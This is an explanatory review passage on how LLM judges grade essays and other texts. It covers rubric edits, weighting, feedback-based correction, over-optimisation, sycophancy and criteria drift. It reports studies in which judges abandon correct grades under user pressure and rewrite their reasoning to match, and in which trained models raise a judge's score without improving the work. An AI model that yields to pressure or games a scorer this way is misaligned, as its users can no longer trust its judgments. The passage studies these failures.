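On word choice, GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Separate calls account for only 0.013 of that gain, and the examples and context account for the rest. Adding the same examples and context to separate calls lowered Llama's agreement from 0.547 to 0.507, below its level with a single call and neither addition. The additions significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 essay criteria. Llama improved significantly on two criteria, got significantly worse on three and showed no significant change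 on eight. Huynh and colleagues always added examples and context together, so it is unclear which of the two helped GPT-4o or hurt Llama.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call could help because a judge that has just given an essay a low score for content may mark down its language too. Llama did significantly better with separate calls on 11 of the 13 essay criteria. GPT-4o did better on six and worse on four, including content in both reading assignments. The effect was much larger on InfoBench, where both judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the questions at once. A teacher with a checklist of yes-or-no questions has good reason to try asking them one at a time, but for graded criteria the benefit depends on the model.

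More examples were not always better either. The original overall rubrics came with 10 to 18 graded essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the opinion essays but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the second reading assignment. Only the opinion examples included reasons for the scores, so the loss may have come from dropping those reasons. The rubrics also differed, so other explanations are possible.

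How well the human graders agreed with each other mattered more than most of the edits. On InfoBench, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.792 with the experts' average where all three experts agreed, 0.559 where two did and 0.220 where none did. The pattern was the same for Llama. It was weaker on essays, where agreement between the two raters made a significant difference on the first reading assignment (0.687 against 0.525) and almost none on the opinion essays. Huynh and colleagues conclude that people must agree with one another before a judge can agree with them. That is sensible, but the comparison doesn't show that getting graders to agree would improve the judge, because some responses may be easier for everyone to score.

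Rewording a rubric can also change scores when the teacher doesn't intend to change anything. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the same rubrics with the criteria in reverse order or in different words. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than with RULERS, the researchers' own method. RULERS has a model convert the rubric once into a checklist with rules about what counts as evidence, then reuses that checklist unchanged for every text.

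RULERS also fits its output to human scores, using 200 graded texts. On ASAP 2.0, a newer essay collection, it reached a QWK of 0.708, compared with 0.541 for a single overall score that Hong and colleagues fitted in the same way, so the fitting doesn't explain the whole advantage. But fixing the checklist in advance may not explain much of it. Without that step, QWK fell only to 0.677, with a standard error of 0.045, so the difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

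### Splitting, combining and rescaling

Splitting an overall judgment into criteria gives the judge simpler questions, but it doesn't reliably bring the final score closer to people's. On InfoBench, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall scores. When Huynh and colleagues instead ranked responses by GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers, tau was 0.474, even with a separate call for each question. The share counts every question equally, but the experts may have cared about some requirements more than others.

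Hong and colleagues found similarly mixed results for older methods across four datasets and four models. Scoring each trait separately and combining the scores gave a higher QWK than one overall score in 11 of the 16 dataset-model pairs, and using a checklist did so in nine. Trait scoring raised QWK for all four models on ASAP 2.0, but on summaries it lowered GPT-4o-mini's QWK from 0.328 to 0.089.

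Once a judge has split its judgment, something has to put the pieces back together. Suppose essay A gets a 5 for evidence and a 3 for organisation, and essay B gets the reverse. If evidence has weight *w* and organisation has weight 1 − *w*, then A's total minus B's is

2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2

A wins if *w* is above 0.5, and B wins if it is below. A rubric that lists both criteria without weights therefore doesn't determine which essay is better, however accurately the judge scores them. If the teacher adds that evidence must count for at least 60 percent, A wins by at least 0.4 under every weighting she allows.

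Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use this as a general test in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. They say a rubric supports a winner only if every permitted set of weights gives the same one. Under a stricter rule, Pareto dominance, one text wins only if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule needs no weights, but it leaves A and B undecided. Huynh and colleagues used it to compare essays because the criteria in ASAP and ASAP++ don't match. For example, ASAP++ scores spelling and grammar, which the original raters were told to ignore.

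Partial information about weights settles more comparisons, but less accurately. On HUMAINE, a set of human ratings, Pan and colleagues found that limited statements about trade-offs settled 2.5 percentage points more of the comparisons than Pareto dominance did. The newly settled verdicts differed from the human rater's overall choice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for verdicts based on dominance.

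A good combining rule can't make up for criterion scores that the rater wouldn't have given. Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule to people's own criterion scores in MultiPref, another set of human ratings, and the result contradicted the same person's overall preference in only 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of other raters instead, the rate rose to 28.8 percent on the same comparisons.

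The grading scale also affects how closely LLM judges agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They compared the two groups' average scores using an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, also falls when one group scores consistently higher. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Everyone could give fractional scores, so having too few scores to choose from doesn't explain the differences.

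The best scale varied with the task. It was 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each result comes from only 25 items, too few for a teacher to base a choice of scale on. The judges' scores on different scales were also not simple multiples of each other. After Li and colleagues converted all scores to a common range, a judge's agreement with itself across scales averaged 0.958 on moral dilemmas but only 0.740 on MT-Bench. A school that moves from a 5-point to a 10-point scale therefore can't double last year's grades and expect the judge's new scores to match them.

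### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If several AI judges disagree about the same essay, the rubric may be unclear. Rewriting the clauses that cause the most disagreement might then improve it without any human grades. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five recent judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, first broke each rubric into short clauses, 75 in all. The five judges then marked a development sample clause by clause, and each clause's score was the share of the ten pairs of judges that disagreed on it. The editing model, which never saw any human ratings, read the texts that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons, then rewrote the most disputed clauses, 23 in total. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

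A rubric might improve just because someone has edited it, so Han and Kim also had the same model rewrite 23 clauses chosen at random from the rest. The judges scored separate evaluation texts under six rubrics: these two, the original, and three other versions. The scoring took 129,770 requests, not counting retries. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation began.

The texts were news summaries from SummEval, replies to medical questions from HealthBench, and conversational replies from USR, all public datasets. The table shows how agreement changed between the original rubric and the version in which disputed clauses were rewritten, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Agreement among judges is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, a rank correlation for USR, and an F1 score for HealthBench, which combines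 missed and false verdicts.

| Dataset | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges agreed with each other more, mostly because of which clauses were chosen. Their agreement was 0.074 higher than after the random edits. The study did not detect the judges moving closer to the experts, but the interval is consistent with a small gain or a somewhat larger loss.

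On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the study's criteria. The gain in agreement among judges on USR was below the required 0.05, and the apparent loss on HealthBench was no longer significant after correction for the nine tests. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the rewritten clauses applied to only 15 percent of the evaluation cases.

Agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones on all three datasets. Each difference could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that rewriting the clauses judges dispute most helps most. Three of the five judges came from the same family as the editing model, which may have favoured wording that those three interpret the same way.

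### Why a clearer rubric can be wrong

Editing a rubric can make judges agree more with each other but less with the teacher. Suppose the rubric asks for "effective use of evidence", and five judges score an essay with many relevant quotations but little analysis. Three judges take the клause to mean plenty of relevant quotations and give the essay a 4. Two take it to mean analysis and give it a 2, as the teacher would. Only four of the ten pairs of judges agree. The editing model then rewrites the clause as "includes several relevant quotations", and all five judges give the essay a 4. All ten pairs now agree, but none of the judges match the teacher.

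If the editing model had chosen the other reading, all five would have matched her. The judges' disagreement shows that the clause has two readings, but not which one she meant. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original grading instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The teacher then only has to settle the few clauses on which the judges split.

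Human graders may also interpret the same rule differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examined answers from the Thai bar exam that failed to name a legal citation. Three examiners and three LLM judges all noticed the omission, but the marking regulations didn't settle how heavily to penalize it. One examiner marked the answers strictly, two put them in a high band, and all three judges chose a band in between. The judges' agreement didn't show which human reading was right, because their band matched neither. The exam board has to decide how heavily to penalize the omission before anyone can write a better clause.

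### Whether judges follow the rubric

Editing a rubric helps only if the judge applies it. Pan and colleagues tested this with a task that required no judgment of quality. They told six open models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. They instructed the models to apply the Pareto rule and not to use majority voting. All six models were right whenever one response dominated or the two were equal. But in 1,345 cases where each response was better on something, so the correct answer was "undetermined", they named a winner between 9 and 81 percent of the time.

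Many of these choices depended on the order of the responses. The six models named the wrong winner 2,233 times in total, and only 577 of those choices stayed the same when Pan and colleagues swapped the two responses. In all 577 cases, the models chose the response that was better on more criteria, although the instructions prohibited deciding by that rule.

Reasoning nearly eliminated this error. In a later test, three models with reasoning turned on made 2 mistakes in 9,720 such cases. Models did worse on actual texts. Pan and colleagues gave four reasoning models pairs of responses where four human raters agreed that each response was better on at least one criterion. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and one open model did so in 35 of 46. Reasoning models could apply the rule to scores they were given, so they probably scored the criteria differently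 from the raters. In 29.8 percent of 400 cases where the rubric gave no trade-off, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner without stating the assumption it needed.

A judge can also apply a clause correctly in its explanation and then report the opposite verdict. One HealthBench clause fails any reply that asks the user for more information. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that a reply consisting only of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Anyone who read only the explanation would have missed the error. The clause was phrased as a prohibition, so it was easy to confuse "met" with the prohibited behavior being present. Rewording the clause positively might help.

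Another approach is to ask a judge for both criterion scores and an overall verdict, then check how well the scores predict the verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calls this schematic adherence. It fits the verdicts with a weighted sum of the criterion scores and with a more flexible formula that includes their squares and products, then uses whichever fits better. According to earlier work it cites, the criterion scores explained 74 percent of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10 percent of the variance in those of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

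The paper treats the unexplained part as the influence of factors outside the rubric. Some of it could equally be random variation, or a way of combining criteria that neither formula captures. A high figure for the explained part can also mislead, because a judge that forms an overall impression first and then adjusts every criterion score to fit would appear to follow the rubric almost perfectly.

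A judge that applies a rubric's words exactly may still miss what graders mean by them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges with human raters on texts that included ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. The judges came closest to the raters where a score level described something visible in the text. They fell short where a level's meaning seemed to depend on what the raters knew from outside the text, such as how other learners write. If the judges were applying the rubric too literally, the teacher could add that knowledge to the rubric. But the study couldn't rule out that the gap came from habits the models share from training or from a tendency to avoid top scores, and adding a sentence to the rubric may do little about either.

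## Correcting a scorer with written explanations

When the teacher changes the essay's grade from 4 to 2, she can also write down why: "Quotes at length but never explains what the quotations show." The comment belongs to one essay, like a graded example, but it also names the feature that mattered, as a line in a rubric would. Software can turn the comment into an instruction for later essays, or an engineer can use it to train the judge.

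### What a reason adds

The grade alone fit several rules, so the teacher needed a second, carefully chosen essay to single out the one about evidence. If the teacher instead writes that only the evidence is at fault, the comment identifies that rule without a second essay.

The comment still doesn't show how large the correction should be, and it records only what she thinks influenced her. She may have marked the essay down partly for its length without noticing.

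Databricks, a data software company, sells tools for correcting LLM judges this way. When it announced one of them, *MemAlign*, the company claimed that a single comment can state a rule that would otherwise take dozens of contrasting examples to teach. It found a smaller benefit in its own test. On one criterion, the correct use of technical terms, comments worked slightly better than grades alone when the judge had five cases or fewer, and the gap narrowed with more cases. Databricks concluded that explanations are worth the effort when experts have time for only a handful of cases, and that grades alone may be enough otherwise.

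### From a comment to a guideline

MemAlign leaves the model itself unchanged and adds to its prompt. Applied to the essay, it would work as follows:

1. The teacher enters the new grade and her comment.
2. A language model rewrites the comment as a general guideline, such as "Quotations count as evidence only if the essay explains them".
3. The program stores the guideline in one list and the essay, with its grade and comment, in another. Databricks calls these lists semantic and episodic memory.
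4. For each new essay, the program puts every guideline into the judge's prompt, along with the most similar stored essays.

A guideline therefore reaches every essay, while a stored example reaches only the essays that resemble it.

A new comment can give the judge a guideline that conflicts with an earlier one. For example, the teacher might later set an exercise in collecting sources and comment on one answer, "Good range of quotations, no commentary needed". The program adds the guidelines to the judge's instructions in plain words, so the teacher can read them and delete or overwrite any that are out of date. MLflow, the open-source toolkit that includes MemAlign, also has a command that removes what the judge learned from chosen cases, according to its manual, *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*.

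*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) uses a similar design but applies a safeguard earlier. A language model turns a legal expert's objection into a rule and an example, and the program adds the rule only if it passes a check for conflicts with existing rules. Such a check can find two rules that contradict each other, but it can't determine which one the expert wants. The teacher, for example, wants both, each for its own kind of assignment. The check will also miss some conflicts. "Reward a wide range of sources" and "Cap essays that don't explain their quotations" conflict only when a student quotes many sources without explaining the quotations.

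### Tests of MemAlign

The published results come from MemAlign's makers, and no independent test seems to have appeared. MLflow labels MemAlign experimental, although *Judge Alignment* in MLflow lists it as the default way to correct a judge.

In the first test, Databricks compared MemAlign with three prompt optimisers, programs that repeatedly rewrite a judge's instructions to raise its score on labelled cases. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, learned from up to 50 cases per dataset. On average across ten datasets, MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03, while the optimisers took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5. On cases it had already seen, MemAlign often matched the experts more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 percent for the optimisers. On new cases, it was better at judging whether answers were correct and about as good on everything else. Its main advantage in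 accuracy was therefore on cases it had stored and could look up again, which isn't evidence that a correction carries over to other essays.

A second test shows more about how the parts work. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, had experts grade 50 data-analysis notebooks written by a Databricks coding assistant. The experts scored each notebook from 1 to 3 on up to nine criteria and gave a short reason for each score. The researchers then corrected the judge with three quarters of the notebooks and tested it on the rest, rotating until every notebook had been in a test set. The table shows the average distance between the judge's score and the experts':

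| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.680 | 0.180 |
| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 |
| Handling missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 |

Only these three of the nine criteria improved significantly. The improvements are large, but some may rest on few cases, because not every criterion applied to every notebook. The averages for missing data are consistent with a sample of 19 or 38 notebooks.

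Nosov and colleagues then removed the stored examples and kept only the guidelines. The gain on missing data disappeared. On a criterion about logging experiments, where the judge had been almost perfect, the error rose from 0.062 to 0.396. The researchers had expected the examples to help less than the guidelines, because 50 notebooks cover only a little of such a varied field.

### Training a judge on reasons

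Guidelines take up space in every prompt, but an engineer can train the judge so that it no longer needs them. Usually, the judge compares two responses, writes out its reasoning and names a winner, and the training process rewards the whole text if the winner matches the human choice. That reward doesn't show whether a judge picked the wrong criterion or applied the right one badly.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used the one or two sentences that human annotators had written to explain each choice. Their method runs the same model in two roles. The "student" sees only the two responses, while the "teacher" also sees the human reason. The student writes a judgment, and at every token the method compares the probabilities that the two roles give to the possible next tokens. Training then moves the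 student's probabilities towards the teacher's, by reducing

average over all positions of KL(student ‖ teacher)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. After training, the judge works without the human reasons.

The reasons had the most effect where the judge chose its criteria. Passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7 percent of the tokens but accounted for 44.4 percent of the total divergence. In one example, an annotator had called a response "difficult to read", and the teacher put almost all its probability on "readability" as the next criterion, while the student had not strongly favored any one criterion. In another, the student was about to judge a story by its originality. The annotator had stressed factual details, and the teacher spread its probability over several alternatives, including correctness and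 fidelity.

Hong, Yu and colleagues suspected that the first kind of position teaches the judge to repeat a particular word, while the second teaches it the idea behind the word. They measured the difference as

ΔH = H(student) − H(teacher)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. They then trained only on the 30 percent of positions with the lowest ΔH, where the reason had tended to widen the choice. The table gives accuracy in percent for a judge with 30 billion parameters, on benchmarks that played no part in the training:

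| Task | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on reasons | Trained on reasons, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 |
| Factuality | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 |
| Staying on topic | 80.00 | 86.26 | 85.66 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.44 | 87.33 | 88.44 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |

The annotators' reasons helped most where the choice of criterion mattered most, and hurt on one set of mathematics problems, where everyone agrees that the right answer should win. Without the selection of positions, the gains and losses cancelled out. Keeping a random 30 percent of positions gave an average of only 79.55, so the choice of positions seems to matter, whether or not the suspicion about repeated words explains it. The comparison with verdict-only training is harder to interpret because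 the new method both uses the annotators' reasons and corrects the judge at each token instead of once per judgment.

The method also needs informative comments. Hong, Yu and colleagues note that it may not help if the feedback is generic or doesn't name the deciding criterion. For example, "quotes at length but never explains" would be specific enough, while "disappointing, see me" would be too generic.

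### Over-optimisation

A school might let students practise by revising their essays until the judge's score stops rising. If the judge overvalues quotations, the first revisions may still help, since many drafts have too little evidence. After that, students replace analysis with quotations, and the essays get worse while the scores keep rising. This is called over-optimisation, in which a writer or model trying to raise a score does so without improving the work.

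The same thing happens when developers use a judge's scores to train another model. For one small step of training, an approximate formula is

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (Aₑ × Aⱼ)

Here *η* is the size of the step, and *Aₑ* and *Aⱼ* are how far the expert and the judge place a text above or below the average for its prompt. Suppose the judge gives +1 to the draft with more quotations and −1 to the other. If the expert gives them +0.5 and −0.5, the average product is 0.5 and training helps. Once both drafts are full of quotations, the expert may prefer the one with fewer, while the judge still gives +1 to the one with more. The average product is then −0.5, and the same training does harm.

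Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to correct an AI judge repeatedly during training. They trained a model against a judge weaker than the expert who checked its work. Each time the expert's scores for the model's texts began to fall, they paused training, collected the expert's written comments on the newest texts, updated the judge and resumed. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and another copy of it judged them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged plans for AI safety experiments. The expert in both was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, so none of the comments came from people.

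They measured success as the share of possible improvement that each method recovered:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Training directly on the expert's scores, on the order of 100,000 of them, gave the best result and raised the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100. Training on the uncorrected judge achieved 8 percent of that gain before over-optimisation set in.

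Putting the expert's comments into the judge's prompt, either as a rubric or as examples, recovered up to 35 percent of the 39 points, or roughly 14 points, with about 50 times fewer expert judgments. Fine-tuning the judge on the comments recovered about 80 percent with up to 20 times fewer judgments, and all 39 points with 3 times fewer. For Haiku 4.5, fine-tuning recovered everything with 10 times fewer judgments, but the prompt methods reached only about 35 percent, less than the 39 percent the uncorrected judge had already reached. Haiku may have been a good enough judge to gain little from extra instructions.

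The prompt methods drew each rubric from only ten commented stories, but the whole run used about 3,000 expert judgments, mostly to choose between versions of the prompt and to detect over-optimisation. The rubrics also stopped helping after the first update. Fine-tuning needed at least 3,000 comments for the stories at the start and another 1,500 at each update, far more than a teacher could write.

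Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores without the comments. With as much data as their most expensive version, it was over-optimised within 200 training steps after every update. The version trained on full written judgments went 800 steps between updates and recovered the whole gain. A third version, trained on the comments alone, did as well as one that had both. These results are better evidence that reasons help than the small early advantage in Databricks' test. However, each method had only one or two runs, and a busy human expert may write less helpful comments than Claude Opus.

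Over-optimisation can produce explicit bad rules. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a program learned from an LLM judge when to speak up in a group conversation. The first judge agreed poorly with human annotators (kappa 0.29), and the program developed a rule to intervene every time a fixed number of turns had passed, which no annotator had endorsed. After the researchers studied the disagreements and rewrote the rubric, kappa rose to 0.70. They seem to have measured this on the same 50 decisions that guided the rewrite, so the figure is probably too high.

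A judge can also give harmful advice because it lacks information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a system revised its answers using comments from a judge that couldn't see the constraints the answers had to meet. On instruction-following tasks, the answers got worse with each round. The same could happen to a student whose judge hasn't seen the assignment sheet.

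### Where comments go wrong

A language model can easily overgeneralise from one comment. It might turn "Never explains what the quotations show" into "Long quotations weaken an essay", which would lower the grade of an essay that quotes at length and analyses every passage. Because MemAlign puts each guideline into every prompt, the mistake would affect the whole class. Overgeneralisation may explain why scoring on the logging criterion got worse when Nosov and colleagues removed the examples, since they blame the guidelines for adding noise to judgments that had been accurate. The teacher can reduce the risk by reading each new guideline before it takes effect and by storing an example of an essay it shouldn't apply to, such as one with long quotations and good analysis.

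Comments from several people may contradict one another. In the Databricks notebooks, the experts disagreed most about how well the assistant had explored the data. The judge's error on that criterion rose by 0.13 after the correction, though this could be due to chance. Removing the stored examples may have helped on that criterion, unlike almost everywhere else. As with a disputed rubric clause, the school has to settle the disagreement before using the comments to correct the scorer.

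A judge may also repeat a comment without acting on it, writing that "the quotations are not explained" and still giving a 4. The closest evidence comes from a study of factual claims, which didn't involve human feedback. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases where judges ruled for one side although the evidence was mixed and they could have said so. When the researchers had the judges list the evidence for and against each claim before ruling, most judges usually listed the counterevidence and then ruled against it. Two open models did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. To test her judge for this fault, the teacher could take an essay with unexplained quotations, add the explanations and see whether its grade goes up.

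### Good reasons and pressure

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting any objection the user makes, which researchers call sycophancy. If the teacher types "this should be a 2" and the judge agrees at once, she can't tell whether it detected the fault or would have agreed to a 5 just as readily.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, respond to challenges on multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question and then received a different answer taken from another model. The first answer was right about half the time, and whenever it was wrong, the challenge was right. Kim and Khashabi presented the same challenges in several ways. In the side-by-side version, the model judged both answers at once, with no user objecting.

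The last column of the table applies their averages to a scorer that is right 80 percent of the time and faces an objection to every answer. With *p* as its initial accuracy, its accuracy changes by

(1 − p) × share of wrong answers corrected − p × share of right answers abandoned

| Form of the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy if 80% were right at first |
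|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | −13.7 points |
| Formal request to assess the full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | −22.9 points |
| Formal request to assess the bare answer | 16.4% | 31.7% | −6.8 points |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | −21.1 points |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | −42.0 points |

The difference between the second and third columns shows how well the models told good objections from bad ones. The side-by-side comparison had the largest difference, at 24.6 points. The flat assertion changed the most answers, but its difference was 17.1 points. The assertion contained no more information than the formal request with the bare answer, so much of its effect came from its wording.

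The reasons themselves had some influence. Kim and Khashabi had another model rate the arguments, and the successful challenges were rated higher on average than the failed ones. But models also abandoned right answers more often when a challenge included full reasoning than when it included only an answer in the same formal wording. The models seldom apologised when they accepted a challenge. They dropped or altered their earlier reasoning to fit the new answer, so a teacher reading the revised explanation might take it for a genuine change of mind.

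Older models showed the same weakness when grading essays. In *My Grade is Wrong!*, Hong, Cai and colleagues (2024) collected 500 argumentative essays and had human coders grade them from 0 to 2 on four criteria. Language models then graded the essays, and ChatGPT, playing the student, objected to every grade, right or wrong. The researchers compared ordinary models with their own system, CAELF, which treats an objection as one argument among several.

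In CAELF, two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one inclined to praise and one to criticise, first discuss the essay. A third turns their points into a map of which arguments attack which others. A program then selects a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together answer every attack from outside. The grade follows from this set. When a student objects, the two copies discuss the objection, and any new arguments go onto the map before the program selects again. An objection can therefore change the grade only if it survives the other arguments. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after one objection:

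| Criterion | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | CAELF before | CAELF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 53.8 | 47.2 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Evidence | 78.6 | 44.2 | 79.0 | 77.0 |
| Position | 69.6 | 55.2 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| Conclusion | 79.8 | 40.2 | 75.8 | 62.8 |

CAELF held up much better on three of the four criteria. It is less clear how well it recognised good objections. Hong, Cai and colleagues report how often each system kept a right grade and corrected a wrong one, but these rates don't always match the accuracies. On the issue criterion, CAELF's rates imply an accuracy of 68.5 percent after the objection, but the table gives 51.0 percent. The figures do match on conclusions, where CAELF kept 76 percent of its right grades but corrected only 23 percent of its wrong ones. Real students might also argue better than ChatGPT did, since they know what they meant to write.

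How a judge should respond depends on who is objecting and to what. A student can point out that her third paragraph does explain the quotation, and the judge can check this against the essay. But the teacher, not the student, decides how much explanation should count, and a judge that disputed the teacher's standard wouldn't be useful. In a chat window both objections arrive as messages from a user, so the software has to distinguish them. It could store the teacher's comments as guidelines and handle the student's objection as Kim and Khashabi recommend, by starting a new session that compares the two proposed grades and the reasons for each.

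## Criteria drift: standards that change while people grade

After correcting forty essays, the teacher may no longer grade the way she did at the start. Suppose she began by marking down any essay that left a quotation unexplained. After reading many essays that explain five quotations and skip the sixth, she decides that explaining most of them is enough. This is criteria drift, in which grading changes the criteria people grade by. The judge learns her standard from her graded examples, rubric edits and comments, so if it learned from her first ten corrections, it may have learned a rule she has since dropped.

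The idea is older than LLM judges. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) studied people who label data for machine learning, for instance by sorting email into spam and not spam. The labellers' idea of the category changed as they worked, which made their labels inconsistent. The researchers called this change concept evolution.

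### Drift, carelessness, disagreement and model change

Inconsistent grades can also come from lapses of attention. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish the ratings people actually give from those they would consistently endorse when working carefully. Carelessness differs from criteria drift because the grader's standard stays the same.

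Two graders can also disagree even if neither has changed their standards. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that honest workers interpret vague guidelines differently, and that screening for poor work can then reject honest work.

Finally, the model may have changed. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers can update or retire a model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such changes either by swapping in a smaller model or by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever two scores seem to fit.

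The teacher can investigate by re-marking some of her first essays without looking at the old grades, and running the judge on them again:

| What changed | Her new grades for the old essays | The judge's new scores for them |
|---|---|---|
| Her criteria | Differ in a pattern she can explain and defend | About the same |
| Her attention | Differ without a pattern | About the same |
| Nothing, but a colleague disagrees | About the same, while the colleague's differ | About the same |
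| The model | About the same | Differ |

Several causes can operate at once, and a handful of essays won't show a pattern.

### From "all" to "most"

The term criteria drift comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine practitioners, all experienced in building software on language models, write automatic tests for a model's output. GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Two participants required all the entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output containing even one that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

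Five of the nine participants reinterpreted a criterion in this way, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule against hashtags should forbid. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

One of the two who had relaxed the proper-noun rule also said twice that they were giving an output they didn't think was bad a bad grade, only to be consistent with earlier grades. Such grades make drift harder to detect because the record looks consistent. They also give a scorer fitted to that record more evidence for a standard the grader no longer believes in.

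### How EvalGen works

The participants used EvalGen, a mixed-initiative tool that Shankar and colleagues built to produce tests and check them against a person's grades. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that produced the outputs and suggests criteria in plain words. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria, and chooses whether program code or an LLM judge should check each one. Users can also grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
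2. GPT-4 writes several candidate tests for each criterion. Every test either passes or fails an output, and EvalGen runs the candidates on all the outputs.
3. Meanwhile, the user marks individual outputs as good or bad. EvalGen alternates between outputs that it expects to be bad and ones it expects to be good. It gives more weight to a failure on a test that most outputs pass.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the candidate test that best matches the user's grades, subject to a limit on how many good outputs it may fail.
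5. A report card shows how well each test, and the whole set, matches the grades. The user can then run the tests on every output and start again with new criteria.

A bad grade in step 3 covers the whole output, so it doesn't show which criterion the output failed. Four participants wanted to grade each criterion separately.

The report card relies on two rates. An output fails the set if it fails any one test:

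coverage = bad outputs that fail the set / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail the set / all good outputs

Adding a test can therefore never lower either rate. Alignment combines them as the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate (FFR):

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

In one trial, a model wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products, and the researchers graded 49 of them as bad. EvalGen's tests had a coverage of 0.73 and a false failure rate of 0.39, which means that they caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. Alignment was

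2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) ≈ 0.66

### The comparison with SPADE

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic method that doesn't ask people for their criteria. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) observed in *SPADE* that developers add instructions to a prompt when they see errors, so the prompt's history records what they care about. If a developer adds "Keep note under 100 words", SPADE can have GPT-4 write a test that checks length. It then picks the smallest set of tests that catches enough bad outputs without failing too many good ones. Across nine sets of prompts, SPADE needed 14 percent fewer tests than simpler methods and had a 21 percent lower false failure rate.

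The comparison used the product descriptions and a medical task, in which a model extracted facts from 84 transcripts of calls between doctors and patients without revealing personal details:

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
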